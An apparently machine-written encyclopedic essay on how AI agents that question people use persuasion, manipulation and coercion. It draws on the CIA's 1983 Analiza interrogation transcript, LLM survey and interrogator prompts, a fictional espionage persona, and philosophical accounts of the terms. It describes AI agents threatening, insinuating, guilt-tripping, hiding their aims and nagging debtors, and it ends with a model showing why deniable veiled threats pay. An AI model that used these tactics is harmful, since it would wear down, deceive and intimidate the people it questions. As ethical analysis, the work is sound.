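# Persuasion and pressure by artificial agents that gather information

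## Machines that question people

Computer programs that question people to learn something from them have existed since at least the early 1980s. In 1983 *Studies in Intelligence*, the in-house journal of the United States Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), published an article about Analiza, a program that interrogated a CIA officer under the pseudonym Joe Hardesty. Such programs are now far more capable, and they question people such as survey respondents, debtors and users of ordinary chatbots. They raise, in a new form, the old ethical question of how far a questioner may go in influencing someone to talk.

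### The Analiza experiment

The public could not read the article, "Interrogation of an Alleged CIA Agent", until September 2014, when the CIA posted hundreds of old pieces from the journal because a former employee, Jeffrey Scudder, had sued for them. The Intercept (2014) reported that the release included 249 of the 419 documents Scudder had requested. ClearanceJobs (2014), a news site about security-cleared work, noted that articles in the journal are not official CIA opinion. The Analiza piece therefore describes something that people at the agency tried, not agency policy.

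Analiza ran on a microcomputer. It searched each of Hardesty's answers for key words and phrases and built a reply around what it found. It used stored questions to move the conversation to new topics. It also recorded the topics already covered, so each session started with more information about Hardesty than the one before.

Reason's *Revealed* reprints the passage on the program's two sets of running scores. The "focus variables" tracked which subjects Hardesty tended to concentrate on. The "profile variables" tracked hostility, inquisitiveness, talkativeness and "understandability", and the program could also ask about these. According to ClearanceJobs, it focused on topics that the subject seemed to avoid as well as those he dwelt on. The 1983 article called this part of the design "probing Joe's vulnerabilities", which is fair, because a personality profile isn't needed to ask a man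 whether he works for the CIA but does help in choosing how to ask him.

Vice's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents* contains the best-known part of the transcript. That part opens with a warning that Hardesty had better straighten out his attitude, or "it will be a long time before you ever leave this country". The warning is an example of intimidation, which means making someone afraid, by an open or veiled threat, to get them to comply.

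When Hardesty asked what the remark meant, the answer was "You know what I mean." When he said he didn't know, the answer was "Think about it." This is insinuation, which conveys a claim, threat or promise without stating it, so that the speaker can deny having made it. Hardesty demanded an explanation of the threat, but the only answer he got was "I think the message is clear."

All of this led up to the question of whether he worked for the CIA. He answered, "Hell, no," and the program responded, "Why do you persist in lying to me?" The accusation is a form of pressure because it makes not answering more uncomfortable or gives it worse consequences. Repetition or urgency can have the same effect.

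The program produced these lines with little more than keyword matching. Hardesty was lying, since he did work for the agency, but the program had no way to detect this and could have made the same accusation after an honest denial. It could also insinuate without understanding its own words. "You know what I mean" works as a reply to almost any question a frightened person might ask, because the listener supplies the threat.

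Other parts of the transcript contain no threats, only repetitive questioning. In the portion that Szoldra reprinted in *6 Of The Most Fascinating Stories From The CIA's Huge Archive*, Hardesty confirmed that his employers trusted him and, when asked who trusted him, named a firm, Worldwide Leasing, Inc. When he asked why he was there, the software replied, "Why do you figure, Joe?" Szoldra considered this repetition typical of interrogations, but it may equally have been all the software could do.

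The CIA was experimenting on one of its own men, Hardesty, although the headlines of 2014 could leave the impression that it had used a machine to catch out its staff. The program played an interrogator for a foreign power, and the threat about leaving the country was part of the role. The article proposed using such programs to train recruits before they faced the risk of a human interrogator. A journalist at ClearanceJobs thought it foolish to assume that the CIA had stopped there, but this was a guess. The transcript is not evidence that machine intimidation works, since Hardesty gave nothing away in the printed exchange.

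People will also tell a machine things without being threatened. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum describes as the first chatbot. It was best known for playing a sympathetic psychotherapist. The Open University retells Weizenbaum's story of a secretary who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, but who asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

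ELIZA was not designed to gather information and did not use what the secretary told it, but the episode matters for later systems that were. Such a system can get information by being pleasant to talk to as well as by being frightening. Both are called elicitation, which means getting a person to reveal information by what one says to them, whether or not they notice the aim.

### The agent, the deployer and the questioned person

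Machine questioning always involves three parties. The artificial agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, in this case its questions and replies. The deployer is the person or organization that sets the agent to work and receives what it learns. The questioned person is whoever the agent seeks information from.

The Analiza experiment had two sets of these roles. In the story, a foreign government used an interrogator on a captive. In reality, the CIA used a program on its own employee, for a purpose the two could share. The words on the screen were the same in both, so anyone who thinks the captive was wronged but the employee was not must be relying on something else, most likely the relationship between the parties.

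The person an agent questions may also be its user. For example, someone may open a chatbot for help with a letter, and the chatbot may ask them a series of friendly questions about their income and health. They have some reason to think the agent is there to serve them, but the deployer may have set it up partly to serve somebody else.

The person being questioned may be an outsider who never chose the agent and gets nothing from it, such as a debtor who answers the phone or a suspect who thinks the stranger in a chat room is a person. Outsiders have no product to stop using, often have no terms of service to read, and may not know that a machine is involved.

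Today's settings fall on both sides of that line. Researchers use artificial agents to conduct survey interviews and longer, open-ended ones. Other agents interview witnesses, telephone people who owe money, or pose as people online to get someone talking. Some chatbots draw personal facts out of users who came to them for something else. How We Get To Next's *Talking With Bots* describes Brad, a program that Merijn Bruijnes and Sabine Strofer studied at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to find out whether such bots could serve as police interviewers that can detect lies.

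The idea of using machines to question people has returned to espionage, where Analiza began, with better tools. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, includes a fictional working day in 2028. A system named MARA identifies a researcher in a foreign ministry, partly from online signs of professional frustration and social withdrawal. Once a human officer authorises it, MARA starts a conversation with the researcher on a technical message board under an anonymous persona, matches its tone to the researcher's past posts, and tests whether the researcher is receptive without revealing why. After about a week, the officer takes over.

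The researcher is an outsider in the fullest sense, unaware of the machine, of the deployer and of the fact that anyone is asking for anything. SCSP expects one system to manage hundreds of such conversations at once. It also warns that an AI without explicit limits could exploit a personal tragedy in ways that a human officer would refuse to, and it wants an accountable human to have the final judgment at every critical point. (The proposal is of two minds about the technology. It counts building trust among the things that algorithms cannot do, and recommends personas that build trust over long conversations.)

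More than forty years after Analiza, *Studies in Intelligence* published another article on the subject, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026). It advises the CIA to consider how AI could make its officers better at persuading the people they recruit. An officer would still do the persuading, so the person being questioned would at least deal with a human being. Mulligan, a former case officer now at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, writes in a personal capacity and makes few claims about what intelligence services already do.

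### How a language model pursues an answer

Most of the agents in these newer settings are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. On its own, a language model has nothing in particular to find out. The deployer tells it what to find out in standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives along with the conversation so far each time it replies.

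The model generates a question from the instructions and the transcript. The person answers, the software adds the answer to the transcript, and the model generates its next question from the longer text. Because the instructions are present at every turn, the questioning can return to its goal after the person changes the subject. The transcript serves the same function as Analiza's memory, and the question bank is no longer necessary.

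*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) offers a harmless example, in which GPT-4 served as a survey interviewer. The researchers instructed it to act as "InterviewGPT", an interviewer seeking to learn more about people's views. They also gave it guidelines from the literature on human interviewing about what to do and what to avoid, including a rule that questions must not "guide or predetermine the respondents' answers". Another instruction was to restate the previous answer now and then, as an attentive human interviewer would.

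*PICon* (2026) prints the full instructions for a model playing a forensic interrogator. The model must assume that the subject is performing a made-up identity and try to "expose cracks" in it. The instructions include a table that gives a series of follow-up questions for any general answer. If the subject mentions having a job, the model must eventually ask for the company's name, then the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the commute route. If the subject professes a religion, the model asks about the denomination, church, pastor and time of the service.

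In this system, the questioner has a checklist of information to obtain, which stays in force throughout the conversation. One component extracts names and claims from the answers, and another evaluates them. The system is designed to test AI personas, which are simulated people who are supposed to keep a consistent story. The same questions could be put to a human with little change in wording, and the last item on the checklist, the person's route to work, would then be sensitive personal information.

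Language models differ from Analiza in where their wording comes from, which affects who is to blame when the questioning turns nasty. Vice judged that Analiza's repertoire included predetermined threats, and if so, somebody at the CIA had written them. A deployer can instruct a language model to obtain a name without mentioning threats or tone. The model generates the wording, and whether it coaxes, nags or frightens depends on its training and any limits in its instructions.

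In *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, a law review note on robot interrogators, McAllister (2017) asks whether such a system merely applies preprogrammed actions or makes its own decisions, and what the answer implies for the responsibility of its designers and operators. The first description fits Analiza's threats well enough. Neither fits a language model well, and the model's designer and operator are often different companies.

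People seem to mind being questioned by a machine very little in research interviews. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a later study with the same main title as the GPT-4 one, asked respondents to rate an interviewer that they knew to be artificial. Average ratings for politeness, clarity, impartiality, ability to motivate and compassion were all above the midpoint of the scale, though compassion scored lower than the rest. Respondents on average found the conversation relaxed and pleasant. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites work by Chopra and Haaland suggesting that AI interviewers can also cut costs while keeping participants satisfied.

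These results come from research interviews with people who knew they were talking to a machine. The results are weak evidence about debtors or suspects, whose interests may conflict with the deployer's.

In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), professional interviewers considered what might happen if an AI suggested follow-up questions during their work. Several worried about offensive or aggressive language, and about questions that cross a personal boundary and leave the human interviewer to repair the damage. One feared "very bizarre remarks" that even a poor human interviewer would not make. A minority thought that an AI following set guidelines might make fewer mistakes than people do, especially with a human ready to step in. All of them were imagining how such a tool would work in practice, so the study documents fears and hopes rather than incidents.

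InterviewGPT and the *PICon* interrogator use the same kind of technology to get answers. Someone who explains a view of democracy after a neutral follow-up question has nothing to complain about. Hardesty, playing a captive, protested, "You have no right to treat me like this." If the foreign power had been real, the threat would surely have wronged him. It is less clear that he would have been wronged by being accused of lying, by being asked the same thing repeatedly, or by a friendlier program that got him chatting about his employer. Which methods of getting an answer do wrong to the person who gives it?

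## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers commonly divide influence over other people into rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion. In rational persuasion, the speaker openly offers reasons and evidence that the hearer can weigh. A courier company's chat agent uses it when it explains that the driver can't find a house without a street name and lets the customer decide whether to give one. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. Manipulation works by tricking people, exploiting them or wearing them down, though philosophers disagree about which of these is essential to it.

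Much questioning falls into this disputed middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He could charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, frighten her, make her doubt her own judgment or threaten to sulk. Any of these tactics might also get her to give him information.

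Not everything in the middle should be condemned as manipulation. A job applicant does nothing wrong by dressing up for the interview, even though good clothes on one day are poor evidence of what he is like on other days. An account of manipulation has to cover Irving's tactics but not the applicant's clothes.

### Four accounts of manipulation

An old account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, it leaves out almost everything that people call manipulation. If Irving nags Tonya until she gives in, for example, she has been thinking about the matter the whole time. The account does fit the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed message makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, but real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way. The best argument for the account is that it explains why manipulation seems opposed to rational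 persuasion.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence on someone's thinking as manipulation. This includes nagging, but also the applicant's clothes and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. The philosopher Massimo Renzo therefore drops the idea of bypassing reason and argues that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there are many kinds of reasons. For example, a clerk who knows that a colleague is stealing may have a moral reason to tell an investigator's chatbot and a selfish reason to keep quiet. If the chatbot plays on her guilt and she talks, she has responded better to the moral reason and worse to the selfish one.

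Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. Lying is the special case that concerns beliefs. The best argument for this account is that it explains many forms of manipulation with one idea. For example, Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and unwarranted jealousy, all of which fall short of the standards for those mental states.

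Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent one. It is influencer-centered because it applies the influencer's own standards. If a company honestly but wrongly believes that the law requires customers to state their income, and its chatbot tells them so, then by the company's standards it has not tricked them. Other philosophers prefer an objective test, under which the customers' false belief would count even though the company shares it.

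Nagging is a counterexample to both versions. Someone who answers a question the ninth time it is asked, to get some peace, may not believe anything false or feel anything unsuitable. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that pressure also works through a mistake, which is choosing against one's own better judgment. This covers the person who gives in and immediately regrets it, but it is less convincing when the nagging is so unpleasant that answering is the sensible way to end it.

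In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is at its core "hidden influence", which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A companion chatbot would fit this description if it inferred from someone's messages that they were lonely at night and saved its personal questions for then.

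Klenk opposes this view but gives the best argument for it in *(Online) Manipulation*. He points out that hiddenness distinguishes manipulation from coercion, because someone threatened with a gun knows exactly what is happening. If people can see the influence, it is hard to say what is wrong with it when they go along willingly, and it looks like coercion when they go along unwillingly.

Klenk still rejects the view, because some manipulation is done openly. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to New York. The father tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. In a harsher case from Moti Gorin, an employee exploits a recovering alcoholic's weakness to beat her to a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, all without hiding his purpose, until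 she relapses.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators choose a method without regard for whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want. The best argument for this is that it covers hidden and open cases alike and still leaves rational persuasion out, since someone who persuades by reasons does care whether the reasons are good. It also fits a common way of building software. A company that tests twenty opening lines and keeps whichever gets the most answers has been careless in Klenk's sense, even if the winning line happens to be true. (Whether manipulation needs an intention is a further dispute.)

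The well-dressed applicant is a problem here too, because he may also care only about the effect. Janice's father poses the opposite problem. In Barnhill's story, he thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents, so he may believe that he is showing her a real reason. In that case he isn't obviously careless, and by his own standards he hasn't tricked her either. Klenk could answer that the father repeats himself because it works, but then the verdict depends on a motive that Janice can't see.

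### Pressure in plain sight

Nagging and guilt trips are often raised as counterexamples, but some philosophers treat them as central cases of manipulation. Marcia Baron's 2003 paper "Manipulativeness", for example, describes manipulation that works by open pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had earlier given the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. He knows what she wants and how she is pressuring him, and he could refuse, though it would be awkward.

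Treating manipulation as a form of pressure has the advantage of placing it on a simple scale, between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. But the view can't explain all manipulation. Iago manipulates Othello with hardly any pressure, and most of the view's defenders claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

Baron looks to the manipulator's character for what cases of manipulation have in common. On this view, manipulative people go too far in how, when and for what ends they try to influence others. The opposite fault is doing too little to influence them, such as saying nothing while a drunk friend gets into a car. But people can go too far without manipulating anyone. A survey agent might keep giving accurate reasons for taking part after the respondent has refused and asked it to stop. I think most people would agree that the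 agent did something wrong, even though every argument it used was fair.

Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. For Cohen, manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, and an act is more or less manipulative depending on how many of them it has and how strongly. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cases. Barnhill offers the more practical advice of finding the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

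Showing that a tactic is manipulative doesn't show that it is wrong all things considered. In one version of an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, needs to know where. Few people would forbid him to manipulate her. Some philosophers hold that the manipulation still counts against what Irving does, but that the lives at stake outweigh it. Others hold that nothing counts against manipulating her in such a case. If an honest question would work just as well, only the first group has a moral reason to insist that Irving ask it. Baron combines the two positions, accepting that some settings, such as games, cancel the objection to manipulation, and that elsewhere the objection stands but can be outweighed.

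### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions, which can be applied to questioning. A questioner coerces someone into talking if he aims to keep them from staying silent and tells them he will make silence worse for them, and they believe him and talk partly to avoid what he threatened. The threat can be a bluff, and it can be implicit as long as the hearer understands it.

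Under Nozick's conditions, an attempt at coercion counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Analiza, the CIA's interrogation program, therefore at most attempted to coerce Joe Hardesty in the printed exchange, since he gave nothing away. Other philosophers, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique, so for them Hardesty's resistance doesn't affect whether Analiza's questioning was coercive.

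The harder problem is telling threats from offers, because they have the same form. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it could be an offer from a drug company with the only cure. The usual solution is to compare how the person would fare after refusing with a baseline, which is how they would fare if the proposal had never been made. The proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

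Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes two baselines, what normally happens and what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one, in which he is not beaten.

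In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer used a two-part test for coercion, based on a moral baseline. First, the proposal must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. Second, it must leave them no reasonable choice but to give in.

Suppose an insurer's chat agent tells a woman whose bicycle was stolen, "Answer or your claim will be delayed." The policy promises a decision within two weeks, and the insurer normally meets that deadline. If the agent is asking who else lives in her house, which has no bearing on the theft, its message is a threat by either baseline, because refusing would leave her worse off than she would normally be and worse off than the policy entitles her to be.

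If the question is when the theft happened, the same sentence becomes a warning, which gives her a good reason to answer if it is true. The insurer can't assess the claim without a date, normally holds up claims that lack one, and has no duty to decide an incomplete claim.

The baselines give different results when the insurer's usual practice differs from its duties. Suppose it usually takes three months to decide, in breach of its promise, and the agent offers a two-week decision to anyone who answers the question about their household. This is a favour compared with normal practice, but under the policy the insurer is demanding personal information in exchange for something she already has a right to. This is a much milder form of the slave case, and Nozick and Wertheimer would both consider it a threat.

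Nozick and Wertheimer disagree about the reverse case. Suppose the policy entitles the insurer to ask for proof of purchase, but the agent asks for it today for the first time. Without the proof, the customer's claim will take longer than such claims normally do, though no longer than the policy allows. She would prefer the old leniency, so this is a threat under Nozick's rule, but not under Wertheimer's test. Wertheimer's answer is better, because under Nozick's rule a company would be threatening its customers whenever it began to apply a fair rule it had neglected. However, Wertheimer's test can't be used until someone settles what the customer is entitled to, which may itself be in dispute.

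The second part of Wertheimer's test depends on how the delay would affect her. Her claim is for a bicycle, so she can probably refuse, complain and wait. If it were for a benefit that pays this week's rent, waiting might not be a reasonable choice, and the threat would then coerce her.

Defining coercion by entitlement has other problems. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Many people would call that coercion, though the officer is entitled to say it. Blackmail is also hard to classify as coercion under this definition. An agent that threatens to report someone's real crime unless they talk is threatening something lawful, and the person has no right to escape the report. Some philosophers therefore add that a threat can be illegitimate because it ties a permissible act to a demand that has no proper connection with it.

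Offers may also be coercive. David Zimmerman argued that an offer coerces when the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better. If the insurer closed its telephone line and offices so that customers had to deal with the information-gathering agent, its offer of faster service might be coercive by this standard.

### One request for a home address

The practical differences between these accounts are easiest to see with a single request. A woman is using an energy company's chat agent, and the company wants her address so it can send a salesperson. In each version the agent asks, "What is your home address?", but sets up the question differently.

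In the first version, the agent tells her about the sales visit and she declines. It replies that it has spent half an hour helping her and finds her distrust hurtful, and it keeps asking. In another, it says it needs the address to check for a power cut on her street. It does check, but doesn't mention the salesperson. In the last, it says she will lose a discount that her contract guarantees.

| Account | Guilt and repetition | Undisclosed sales purpose | Loss of guaranteed discount |
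|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Manipulation, if misplaced guilt moves her | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if the threat is real |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulation | Depends on why the agent gave that reason | Unclear, since the threat does give her a reason |
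| Open pressure (Baron) | Manipulation | Not this form of manipulation | Beyond pressure if it coerces her |
| Coercion (Wertheimer) | Not coercion | Not coercion | Coercion, if she has no reasonable alternative |

The accounts disagree most sharply about the guilt-tripping version. The woman can see what the agent wants and how it is trying to get it, so nothing is hidden. Noggle's verdict depends on why she gives in. Nobody owes a program their address in return for its time, so guilt would be out of place, and if she gives in out of guilt, the agent has tricked her. If she gives in because she is tired of the question, nothing is wrong on Noggle's 1996 account, and to object he would need his later idea that she has acted against her better judgment.

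The undisclosed purpose is the opposite case, because it fits the hidden-influence account but not the open-pressure one. The agent puts no pressure on her and says nothing false, but she can't weigh a sales visit that she doesn't know about. A rule against hidden influence alone would therefore stop the agent that tells the power-cut story but allow the one that appeals to hurt feelings.

### The definitions in AI research

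Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation have to define it before they can count instances of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, which is influence that someone is entitled to exert and that wrongs no one.

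Their report illustrates the problem. Earlier, it describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness "or consent". The woman who gives her address to stop the guilt-tripping is fully aware of what is happening, so the definition based on awareness and understanding seems to exclude her. The definition that mentions consent might include her, because it is debatable whether she consents.

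In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, and treat manipulation as a harmful form of it. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They cite Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Noggle in support, although those philosophers disagree with one another. The paper's definition is broad and probably covers both the guilt trip and the undisclosed sales visit.

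Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm, and they use this distinction in their experiments. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and on their definition all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, to their detriment. An agent that tries to trick someone into revealing their address and fails has still done process harm. This resembles the dispute over whether Hardesty's interrogator coerced him, except that here a failed attempt still counts as manipulation.

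*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents influence other AI agents. It distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion, but has no separate category for manipulation. Persuasion includes social pressure and framing as well as rational argument, so it would cover both the guilt trip and an honest explanation of why the company wants the address. Coercion means threatening and imposing costs, regardless of what the target is entitled to. By that definition, the insurer that starts asking for proof of purchase could be coercing its customer, which Wertheimer would deny.

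This simplification is reasonable for Smith and colleagues, who want to know which methods change another program's decision, not whether the program was wronged. It would be a poor standard for questioning people, because an agent could get a home address by making someone feel guilty until they gave in, and this would be recorded as successful persuasion.

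## Pressure, insinuation and intimidation

A collection agency uses an artificial agent to text a man who owes $900. The agency wants the name of his employer, because a court may later order that employer to pay part of his wages to his creditors. In this example, he has no duty to say where he works. The agent can wear him down, drop hints or frighten him. These tactics overlap, since a hint can carry a threat and a threat makes silence more uncomfortable, but each influences people in a different way.

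### Pressure

Pressure can work by making silence so unpleasant that answering looks like the easiest way out, even if the person has no reason to think that answering is a good idea. In *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of research on false confessions, Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a well-documented tendency to give immediate consequences more weight than later ones, especially under stress. Suspects have confessed so that they could sleep, make a phone call or go home. Similarly, a debtor might name his employer to stop his phone buzzing at dinner, and only later find that money has been taken out of his pay.

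Persistence is the easiest kind of pressure to defend. People misread questions, answer half of them or forget. A set of principles for British police, which Kassin and colleagues reprint, allows interviewers to look beyond the first answer and adds that "Questioning is not unfair merely because it is persistent." That seems right while a question is still open. Once the man has said that he won't answer, a further request tells him nothing new except that another will follow. (The British principles also let police go on putting questions to a suspect who stays silent, but a collection agency has no crime to solve.)

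An agent that repeats a question may also get a worse answer than the first, because the person may conclude that their first reply was wrong and change it. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson's test of suggestibility measures, among other things, how much people change their answers after negative feedback, a tendency related to anxiety and self-esteem.

An accusation makes silence look like an admission. American police trained in the Reid technique, the country's most influential interrogation method, begin by asserting the suspect's guilt and then rebuff every denial, so that denying becomes more stressful than confessing. Accusations can also make innocent people seem guilty. In a 2003 experiment, Kassin and his co-authors had only some participants commit a mock crime, and led some questioners to presume guilt. Those questioners asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder, which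 made the suspects sound defensive. People who later heard the tapes judged these suspects guilty even when they were innocent.

Some accused people come to doubt themselves. In 1973 police told Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old who had found his mother dying, that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. He said the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he described cutting her throat, which he had not done.

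An accusation can still be fair if there are grounds for it. If the agency's records show that wages reached the man's account in March, the agent may say so and ask him to explain. A groundless accusation is merely unpleasant, because it gives him nothing specific to correct.

False urgency makes a person act on a false belief and takes away the time to think or ask someone for advice. The message "Reply within ten minutes or we escalate your case" creates false urgency if nothing happens after ten minutes. Telling the person about a real deadline is different, because hiding it would harm them. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the consequence would follow even if the agent had never mentioned it. A court hearing on Friday takes place whether or not anyone texts the person about it, so telling them is a true warning.

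The test has a gap. The agency could decide to end its repayment discount at midnight purely because midnight deadlines get more replies. The agent would then be telling the truth, and the discount would end even if the agent didn't mention it, but the agency would have created the deadline to hurry him. It therefore makes sense to also ask whether the deadline has any other purpose.

Exhaustion impairs judgment. Sleep loss reduces attention, makes people more open to leading questions and makes it harder for them to foresee the consequences of their actions. In Drizin and Leo's study of 125 proven false confessions, the interrogations whose length was recorded averaged 16.3 hours, while North American investigators estimate that a typical session lasts 1.6 hours. The sleep research is consistent with the idea that long interrogations cause false confessions, but this comparison can't prove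 it, because police may simply spend longer questioning suspects who keep denying guilt, as innocent people do.

A texting agent can't lock anyone in a room, but it can keep someone awake by messaging them from two in the morning until six. A long interview may tire people without wronging them if they know they are free to stop, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for tiring them on purpose.

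### Insinuation

The usual explanation of how speakers convey something without stating it starts with the philosopher H. P. Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative exchange of information. Listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, brief and direct. When a remark doesn't seem to meet these expectations, they look for an unstated meaning that would make sense of it, which Grice called an implicature.

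*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives a polite example of indirect speech, in which a guest says it would be awesome if you could pass the salt. The remark is exaggerated and, taken literally, irrelevant, so you work out that he wants the salt. A gangster relies on the same reasoning when he admires a shop and adds that it would be a shame if something happened to it. A stranger's idle thoughts about accidents would be irrelevant, so the shopkeeper looks for another meaning and infers a threat.

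In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp explains that an insinuation has a harmless literal message and a risky unstated one. A speaker who is challenged about the second claims to have meant only the first. One of her examples comes from a 1926 newspaper report about bank robbers in Detroit who stopped a cashier in the street. They asked how his children were, whether he thought a lot of them, and whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything broke up his nice little family.

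The collection agent could do something similar by text: "You have a steady job and a family. It would be a pity to complicate that." The agent doesn't state what the agency will do, so the debtor has to imagine it.

Philosophers disagree about how well insinuation protects the speaker. Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, argues that only someone who states a thing explicitly takes full responsibility for its truth. She goes further in a passage quoted by Camp, where she says a speaker "can be nailed" for what she stated but never for what she insinuated. To identify a hint, the hearer has to judge the speaker's private intentions. If the speaker lies about those intentions, others may suspect her but can't refute her.

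Camp agrees that hints are hard to prove, and explains that they depend on subtle assumptions, specific to the occasion, that an outsider may not share. But she rejects the idea that a speaker can always deny a hint successfully. In her view, a denial holds only if there is another reasonable set of assumptions under which the words would have been sensible to say and would have meant something else. If every reasonable reading carries the same objectionable message, the speaker is answerable for it. The test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words, whatever the actual speaker claims to have meant.

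Camp's standard is more useful for artificial agents because it can be applied without first deciding whether a program can mean a threat. By her standard, the agent's message about complicating the man's life is probably still deniable, since it could be clumsy sympathy about the strain of debt. Analiza's "You know what I mean" has hardly any innocent reading, because it follows a warning about never leaving the country.

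The debtor has no good reply. If he carries on as though he had heard a threat, the threat becomes part of the accepted background of the conversation. If he asks, "Are you threatening me?", the agent can answer that the debtor was the one who mentioned threats. Camp describes two less direct options. He can be pedantically literal and ask what exactly would get complicated, or he can reply with a hint of his own.

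People often hint for innocent reasons. They hint at romantic interest, a wish for a pay rise or a complaint about the housework to spare feelings, including their own. Monaco argues in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* that a speaker can insinuate something without intending to use the deniability. If the agent asks whether another day would be easier, hinting that it has registered the man's distress, he can accept or decline without having to discuss how he feels. Deniability protects him in that case, but it protects the agency when the hint is a threat.

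### Why a veiled threat pays

Pinker and colleagues built a small mathematical model of why people hint. Their example is a driver deciding whether to bribe a police officer who may be honest, but the model also applies to an agency choosing between an open and a veiled threat.

Some debtors would give in to a threat, but a proportion *q* would resist and, if they had evidence, complain to a regulator. The agency loses *c*₀, perhaps in goodwill, if it gets the answer by a threat. It loses a larger amount, *c*₁, if it fails to get the answer, and a still larger amount, *c*₂, if a complaint succeeds. The agency chooses how direct its message will be, on a scale from a plain question to an explicit threat.

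Timid debtors recognise the threat and give in at one point on that scale, *d*c. At a higher point, *d*h, the wording is plain enough for a resister's complaint to succeed. With illustrative costs of 1, 10 and 100, and with 30% of debtors resisting, the expected costs per debtor are as follows.

| Message | Directness | Expected cost | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, which the man declines | below *d*c | *c*₁ | 10 |
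| Veiled threat | between *d*c and *d*h | *qc*₁ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀ | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 |
| Open threat | above *d*h | *qc*₂ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀ | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7 |

The veiled threat is the best choice here and the open threat is the worst. If only 5% of debtors would resist, an open threat would cost 5.95, which is less than a plain question, but a veiled threat would cost only 1.45. An open threat is better than a plain question whenever *q* is below (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(*c*₂ − *c*₀), which is 9/99, or about 9%. A veiled threat always costs *q*(*c*₂ − *c*₁) less than an open one, a saving of 27 in the first case, because each resister costs the agency 10 instead of 100.

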